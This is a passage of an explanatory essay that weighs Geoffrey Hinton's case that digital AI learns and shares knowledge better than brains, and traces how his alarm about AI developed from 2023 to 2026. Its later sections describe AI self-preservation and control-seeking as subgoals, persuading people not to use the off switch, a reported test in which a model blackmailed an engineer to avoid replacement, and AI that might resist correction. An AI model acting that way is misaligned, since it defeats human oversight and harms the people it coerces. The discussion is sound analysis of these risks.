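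Hinton had made much of this objection himself in 2021, when he told Hanson that brains have many connections and little experience, while models have few connections and a lot of experience. Llama 3, for example, was trained on nearly 40 tokens for each of its 405 billion weights. A method could easily be good at learning from little experience and poor at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections, or the reverse. Hinton at first took the contrast as a sign that the brain uses a different algorithm from backpropagation. In 2023 he took much the same facts as a sign that backpropagation is the better algorithm, which follows only if packing knowledge tightly matters more than learning from little experience.

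### Learning from little data

People are usually thought to be much more data-efficient than machines, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of experience. Yann LeCun, Hinton's former collaborator and then head of AI research at Meta, gave Rothman the example of driving. He said any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours of practice with hardly any supervision, while self-driving cars took hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. That is at least ten thousand times as much practice. The cars have improved a great deal since then, but this doesn't answer LeCun's point about how much experience they needed.

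At the CBMM panel, Hinton replied that people had been making the wrong comparison, between an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network. He said there is "not nearly so much difference" when the undergraduate is compared with a trained language model on a new task. The model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt because, like the student, it starts with extensive prior knowledge about the world.

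This works rather well against the driving example. A sixteen-year-old has spent about 93,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances before the first lesson, and that total is not so far from LeCun's figure for the cars. (The teenager also used those hours to learn everything else.)

It works less well as a defence of backpropagation. The student acquired those expectations from one childhood and from evolution, while the model needed trillions of words. Evolution can't have supplied many of the details, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each. That is far too little information to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, though it can specify a good deal of wiring and the rules for learning. A model that learns from examples in its prompt also normally does so with its weights fixed. Backpropagation built that ability during training,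 but the model learns the new task through a different process, which runs in the network's activities.

The BabyLM results are somewhat more favorable to backpropagation. On tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries in 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. These entries went through the same text many times, and the tests covered language much more than knowledge of the world. Still, developers with plenty of text have had little reason to find out how much a model can learn from a small amount.

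Hinton now expects models to need less new data. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that if a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, the contradiction is a training signal that requires no new data. He thinks models can get "hugely smarter" this way. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to work out whether the error is in the old belief, the new conclusion or the reasoning that led to it, which is easier in mathematics than in history.

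For now, the evidence supports "better" only in the sense Hinton gave at EmTech, that backpropagation stores a great deal of knowledge in a modest number of weights when given an enormous amount of data. Nobody has shown that it learns more than a brain does from the same experience.

### How copies share what they learn

Two identical copies of a model might both have a particular weight set to 0.50. Each copy uses its own data to compute a change to that weight, +0.04 in one and −0.02 in the other. The average is +0.01, so both copies change the weight to 0.51. They do the same for all the other weights, which makes them identical again.

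At EmTech, Hinton gave the example of 10,000 copies and said that whenever one of them learns anything, all the others know it. This slightly overstates how much they share. The copy that computed a change of +0.04 got +0.01 after averaging. If one copy out of 10,000 computed +0.04 and the rest computed no change, the weight would move by 0.000004. Engineers can compensate up to a point by taking bigger steps, but the copies still share a compromise between their separate changes.

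It is also a familiar compromise. If every copy computes its gradient on an equal share of the data, then the average of those gradients is exactly the gradient on all the data together:

(gradient on A + gradient on B) / 2 = gradient on A and B combined

The two copies therefore change their weights as one model would after processing both shares of the data. AI companies routinely train large models this way because one machine could never get through the data in time. Ten thousand copies that each train on a million words learn about as much as one model that trains on 10 billion words. The copies don't learn any more from each word, but a job that takes them a month would take a single copy more than 800 years.

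This speed lets digital models learn from far more cases than a person can. Hinton compares a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, the first doctor has probably seen about one case and the second about 100,000, enough to notice patterns that nobody could find in one.

In the argument from connections, chatbots' knowledge is evidence that backpropagation is a better way of learning. But that evidence is much weaker if sharing explains why they know so much, as Hinton wrote in the longer abstract. He can't count the same thousandfold difference in full as evidence for both premises.

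### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton often compares the two kinds of sharing in bits. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, he puts a sentence at about 100 bits, one ten-billionth as much. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) puts human conversation at roughly ten bits per second, and at that speed it would take about 3,000 years to say a trillion bits.

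These numbers measure the size of the message, not the amount of knowledge in it. Suppose a copy reads a million words before it shares. At 15 words and 100 bits per sentence, the text contains about 7 million bits. The weight changes depend only on that text and on the old weights, which the other copies already have. So the trillion-bit message gives them no information that they couldn't get from the text, and sending the text would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the bandwidth. Sharing the weight changes does save the other copies the work of learning from the text. That is a large saving, and a person who has just understood quantum mechanics can't offer it to a friend. But it doesn't mean that copies share ten billion times as much knowledge as people do, and the phrase "millions of times more efficient" in the University of Bristol abstract needs the same caution.

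Averaging also requires that the copies share a design and don't drift too far apart. In the small network from the explanation of backpropagation, the output was the input times w₁ times w₂, and the target was 2. One copy could reach the target with weights of 2 and 1, and another with −2 and −1, but averaging them gives weights of 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs 0. Copies that start from the same weights and synchronise regularly avoid this problem, which is why Hinton, in his interview with Sana, has them do only "a tiny bit of learning" between exchanges.

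Regular exchanges are slow, since sending a trillion bits takes ten seconds even at 100 billion bits a second. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to show that eight copies could communicate 500 times less and do about as well. This makes sharing more practical and is another sign that most of those bits carried little useful information.

Learners that are not identical have to use distillation. In Hinton's account of how people do this, he produces sentences and the listener works out how to change their own weights so that they would have said the same thing. A network can give its student more information. Shown a handwritten 2, it might assign a probability of 90% to "2", 8% to "3" and 2% to "7", and the student adjusts its weights until it gives similar numbers. The student learns that this 2 looks slightly like a 3, which the label "2" alone would have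 left out. The student still has to work through the examples, so distillation is slower than copying weights.

Distillation has the advantage of working between different kinds of learners. People can share knowledge with anyone who knows their language, and one book can teach millions. Language models got most of their knowledge from text that people wrote over a few thousand years of sharing knowledge this way.

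### Does backpropagation scale better?

An analog device can learn by trial and error, one weight at a time, even if nobody knows its exact properties. But Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that each test needs a few hundred images, so a large network would take billions of years to learn to recognise birds this way. Changing all the weights at once in random directions takes fewer runs, but it makes the effect of any one weight hard to separate from the effects of the others. The number of runs needed for a clear result still grows with the number of weights.

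Forward-Forward was an attempt to do better, but work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hinton's judgement that such methods scale worse than backpropagation. Forward-Forward fell further behind as the images got harder and the number of classes grew. The experiments also ran on digital computers, so they overstate how well it would work on analog hardware.

So the premise looks true, but it is about procedures that people have found for analog hardware, and Hinton's conclusion is about biological computation. The brain is analog hardware in his sense, and it runs a procedure that nobody has identified but that evidently scales to 100 trillion connections. Backpropagation works better than every analog method engineers have tried. This is a good reason to build digital AI, and it probably explains why Hinton gave up on his own project, but it is much weaker evidence that backpropagation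 works better than the brain's procedure.

### What has happened since

In his abstract, Hinton gave no date beyond "soon". In 2026, according to Fortune, he said he expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might match Einstein within about 20 years.

The forecast about mathematics already looks cautious. By December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field.

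The mathematics is also evidence against the old objection that models trained on human writing can only repeat what people know. In the Sana interview, Hinton answered this objection by describing an experiment in which he trained a digit-reading network on data with half the labels wrong. The network still got its error down to 5% or less. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong answer appears only about 6% of the time, so the right one, at 50%, is easy to find. Human errors are not spread so evenly, since people often make the same mistake. New proofs are much stronger evidence that models can go beyond their training data.

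None of this shows which premise explains the models' success, because the leading models all use backpropagation, train as many copies in parallel and read far more than any person could. They also reason internally, which the Cambridge abstract did not mention. Hinton had predicted at EmTech that models would start to do this and would then get "much smarter". Developers have since trained them to do it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The results of 2026 could look the same even if the brain learned more from each word and models did better only because they had more data and practice.

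To test the claim about learning, someone would have to train a network by backpropagation on what one child sees, hears and does in the first ten years of life, then compare it with the child. BabyLM does this with only the words.

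## How much of Hinton's alarm came from this argument

Hinton became alarmed without waiting for a test of his argument about digital models. That argument seems to have been the main reason he decided, in early 2023, that AI would overtake people much sooner than he had thought. Chatbots that could explain jokes were another reason. The argument explains less of why he expects such AI to be dangerous, because his reasons for expecting danger would apply to any sufficiently capable machine, digital or not.

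### From February to May 2023

Before 2023, Hinton already believed that machines could think. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an interview apparently from January 2023, he said that in principle they could think without any senses, though sensory input makes an intelligent system much easier to build. But in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), from the week of his Nobel ceremony, he says he had always thought superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, was "a long way off". He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that ten years earlier he would have said AI that can answer any question at the level of a not very good expert was 30 years away, but ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

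His change of mind and his departure from Google followed within a few months:

- February 2023: Hinton has what a profile in TIME calls a "slow eureka moment", spread over the month. He decides that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already".
- About March: He starts talking to people who already fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. They encourage him to go public, and he decides to leave Google, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).
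- 1 May: The *New York Times* announces his departure. Ten minutes later he meets Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, and says he has been unable to sleep for months.
- 2 May: MIT Technology Review publishes an interview in which he says he has "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI will become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- 3 May: He sets out the argument at EmTech.

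Hinton only spoke about February later, but the sleepless months he mentioned on 1 May are consistent with that date. His public statements before May are less reliable evidence of what he believed, because he still worked for Google. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forum post, describes an earlier interview in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios and praised Google's care.

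### Why he left Google

Hinton's resignation may be a poor measure of his alarm, though people often treat it as one. He has said several times that he would have retired at 75 anyway, and he told Zhao that he only timed his exit so that he could speak freely on 1 May. Fortune reported at the time that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns, but Brown was already giving Hinton's age as part of the reason in May 2023. Hinton had turned 75 the previous December, before he became alarmed.

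His actions after retiring are better evidence. He turned down a policy job at Google and spent the following months giving interviews and talking to governments. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile from late 2023, reports that his media handler at Google had warned him that this could overshadow all his other achievements. Hinton said he didn't really care about his legacy.

Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who also worked for the AI company Anthropic, was one of the people who urged Hinton to speak out. Hinton dates his fear to the beginning of 2023 and these conversations to around March. So Grosse seems to have had more influence on his decision to go public than on his beliefs, though talking to someone with the same fear may well have strengthened it.

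### What changed his mind

Hinton traces the change to his failed attempt to run large language models on analog hardware. As he made his AI more like a brain, it used less power, but according to Toronto Life it also got worse, and it couldn't share what it learned as quickly as digital models can.

Chatbots also surprised him. Toronto Life reports that ChatGPT could explain why his jokes were funny and solve the brain teasers he gave it, which was "way more reasoning" than he and others had expected from such systems a few years earlier. He gave this more weight in June 2026, when he said that "a combination of two things" had made him realise the danger, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. The first was seeing chatbots understand jokes, particularly the chatbots Google had built before OpenAI's. Explaining a joke had always been his test of whether a machine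 really understands. The second was apparently the advantage of being digital, which he was discussing two minutes later.

The dates suggest that seeing a model explain jokes was not enough on its own to alarm Hinton. Google published examples of PaLM, one of its language models, explaining jokes in April 2022, ten months before the "eureka moment". The facts about how copies of a network can share what they learn weren't new to him either. In 2012, Google engineers were already training networks by having many copies pool their gradients. Hinton spent that summer working there with Jeff Dean, one of the engineers behind the system, as he told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field.

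It seems more likely that the two observations mattered together. Hinton saw from the chatbots that digital networks had become good at something he associated with real understanding. The analog project gave him a reason to think that they would overtake the brain instead of levelling off below it. In Digital Watch, he says the realisation made him think that AI would surpass people sooner and that it was "just a better form of intelligence".

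The argument about hardware could also change a forecast of when AI would match the brain. If AI had to become more like the brain to match it, progress would depend on discoveries nobody had made, including how the brain learns. If the existing design was already better, developers might only need to make it bigger. TIME estimated in 2023 that models could reach 100 trillion connections, about as many as the brain has, in less than five years. The number of connections is a poor measure of intelligence, but Hinton no longer had his old reason for expecting a long wait.

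Others became alarmed without spending years on analog hardware. Grosse and the other people Hinton talked to in March were already scared, and Hinton says that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun, has very similar views about the dangers. So someone who rejects Hinton's argument could still share his fear because of what the models can do.

### How his account has changed

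In every account, Hinton's change of mind comes in early 2023 and involves the idea that digital intelligence is better than the brain, but his explanation of why it is better has varied. In May 2023 he gave two reasons, the learning algorithm and sharing. Fortune (2023) reported that he made the point about sharing to the BBC in the first days after his announcement. When he explained the change to Thompson in 2024, and later to Mitchell, he mentioned only sharing.

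He also gave Mitchell a new reason why sharing matters. A computer can process stored images far faster than a brain can, but it can't speed up a conversation with someone who replies slowly. An AI agent acting in the real world therefore gains experience at the world's pace, and the only way to gain it faster is to run many copies. Ten thousand copies can collect more than a year of experience in an hour. This is a better argument than his comparison of a trillion bits with a hundred, because it depends on how much experience the copies gain rather than the size of their messages.

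Hinton has not completely stopped talking about the learning algorithm. In February 2026, on the StarTalk podcast, he said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to adjust its connections, whereas people know how to do this in computers. According to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026), a host replied that people had therefore built something better than the brain at this one function. Hinton said the idea that digital intelligence might be better than analog intelligence had made him "really nervous" in early 2023.

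His memory seems reliable on the date and on the role of the analog project, which he has described consistently since 2023. It is less reliable on how much each cause mattered. Jokes, for example, are a prominent cause in the 2023 profile and the 2026 interview but are missing from his answers to Thompson and Mitchell. He also told Mitchell that he had meant to warn only about AI taking over, and that journalists drew him into talking about misuse. But on the day he announced his departure, he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He may remember best the part that mattered most to him, as with the 2017 interview.

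The argument also can't explain all of Hinton's alarm. He worries about misuse, such as fake videos and cyberattacks, and about job losses, none of which require AI to be better than a brain. By 2025 he was blaming mass unemployment on capitalism, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### His forecasts since 2023

Hinton's forecast changed a lot in early 2023 and has hardly changed since. Later that year he thought AI would become smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In December 2024 he gave a 50% chance that this would happen in five to 20 years, then remembered that he had guessed the same range a year earlier and changed it to "between four and 19 years", which kept the dates the same. He told Mitchell that it would very likely take more than five years and might take 20.

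At the end of 2025 he told Zhao that the money and talent going into AI would probably bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. But he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, when you can clearly see a car 100 yards ahead but can't see one at 200 yards. He thinks a forecaster has some chance of seeing three years ahead but that ten years is "much too far", and by that standard most of his own range is guesswork.

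### From more capable to dangerous

A machine can be more capable than people without being a threat to them. Hinton's reasons for expecting a threat go roughly like this:

1. People give an AI system a goal and let it choose its own subgoals, since it would be much less useful if it had to ask about every step. Someone who wants to get to America, for example, first has to get to an airport.
2. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system has to stay in operation to achieve anything, and it can achieve more if it has more control.
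3. An intelligent system will work this out for itself, even if nobody gave it those subgoals.
4. A system much more intelligent than people could get control, even if all it could do was talk. It could persuade whoever was in charge of the off switch not to use it.

On the last point, Hinton asks people to imagine a world run by two-year-olds, where an adult could take power by promising free candy. He said at EmTech that models will have learned to manipulate people from sources including "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" (Fortune, 2023).

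Only the fourth step requires AI to surpass people, and none of the steps requires it to be digital. The argument about learning and sharing is a reason to expect AI to reach the fourth step soon, which makes the danger more urgent. If that argument is wrong, the danger comes later or from some other kind of machine.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, because control may be useful for a goal without being worth the trouble. An agent that has to book one flight gains almost nothing by taking over the airline, and once it has booked the flight it has no further reason to keep running. The reasoning is stronger for open-ended goals, such as raising a company's profits year after year, because more control remains useful. Companies have strong incentives to give AI such goals.

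Hinton told Zhao that this behaviour has already appeared. In the experiment he described, a model learned from emails that an engineer might turn it off and was having an affair, then threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's researchers ran the test. They invented the company and the emails, and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The result is evidence that a model can reason its way to blackmail, but poor evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

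LeCun replies that AI will not have destructive "emotions" such as an instinct for self-preservation unless people build them in, and he told Toronto Life that he doesn't see why anyone would want to. This seems right about emotions. People who want to dominate others inherited that wish from ancestors who competed for food and mates, and a language model has no such ancestors. But in Hinton's account, a system would seek control even without emotions, because control helps it reach its other goals, just as a traveller goes to the airport to get somewhere else. To answer this, LeCun would have to show that developers can reliably train AI not to pursue such subgoals, and Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

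Much of the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is about how capable AI is. Hinton agreed with Thompson that this is a main difference between them, and that he sees AI as far more powerful than LeCun does. "Yann thinks a cat's more intelligent," he said. The evidence has moved towards Hinton's view, since AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether AI would seek control.

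David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, describes a danger that LeCun's reply does not address, one that does not depend on AI wanting anything. He expects companies and countries to hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that refuse will fall behind, until people have little influence left.

The danger also doesn't depend on whether AI has experiences. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reported in June 2026 that Hinton now says models are already conscious. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to similar remarks that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about consciousness. But a chess program can trap its opponent's king without being conscious, and a system that plans well enough could pursue control in the same way.

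### Would analog AI be safer?

Hinton has suggested that analog AI might be safer than digital AI because analog systems cannot merge what they have learned. An analog AI also could not escape by copying itself to another computer.

These advantages are real, but they only slow AI down. An analog system that pursued goals would have the same reasons to seek control, and perhaps a stronger reason to protect itself, since it would have no backup. It could still cooperate with others through language, as people do. Safety testing would also be harder because each analog device would need its own tests. Copies of a digital model have the same weights, so a fault found in one exists in all of them.

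The larger problem is competition. Hinton never got his analog language models to work, and companies racing to build the most capable AI have little reason to choose a weaker kind.

### Whether a safe design is possible

In 2023 Hinton saw no solution. He told Toronto Life that people would have no chance of keeping control if AI wanted it. At a conference in Las Vegas that year, he said he wished the problem were like climate change, where one can at least say "Stop burning carbon." He also doubted LeCun's idea that a good AI could stop a bad one. When Thompson raised it, Hinton said "I'm not convinced", according to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*.

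Hinton became more hopeful in 2025. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he proposed building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. He thinks such an AI would not remove this care from its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts. He has also come closer to LeCun's idea, telling Zhao that it would take other AI "mothers" to control a rogue one.

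Hinton's proposal describes the result he wants but gives few details of how to achieve it. He suggests rewarding good behaviour and choosing training data more carefully, and he admits that better data won't solve the whole problem. His point about mothers is also a reason for caution. If an AI that cares about people would refuse to stop caring, then an AI whose training went slightly wrong might refuse correction too. Developers would therefore have to get the training right before the AI became capable enough to resist.

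In May 2026 Hinton said that people could still make AI that cares about them, but that "nobody's putting much effort into that". He blamed the race between companies to build the smartest system. CEOInterviews describes him as more optimistic about safe designs than he was a year or two earlier. He still puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg.
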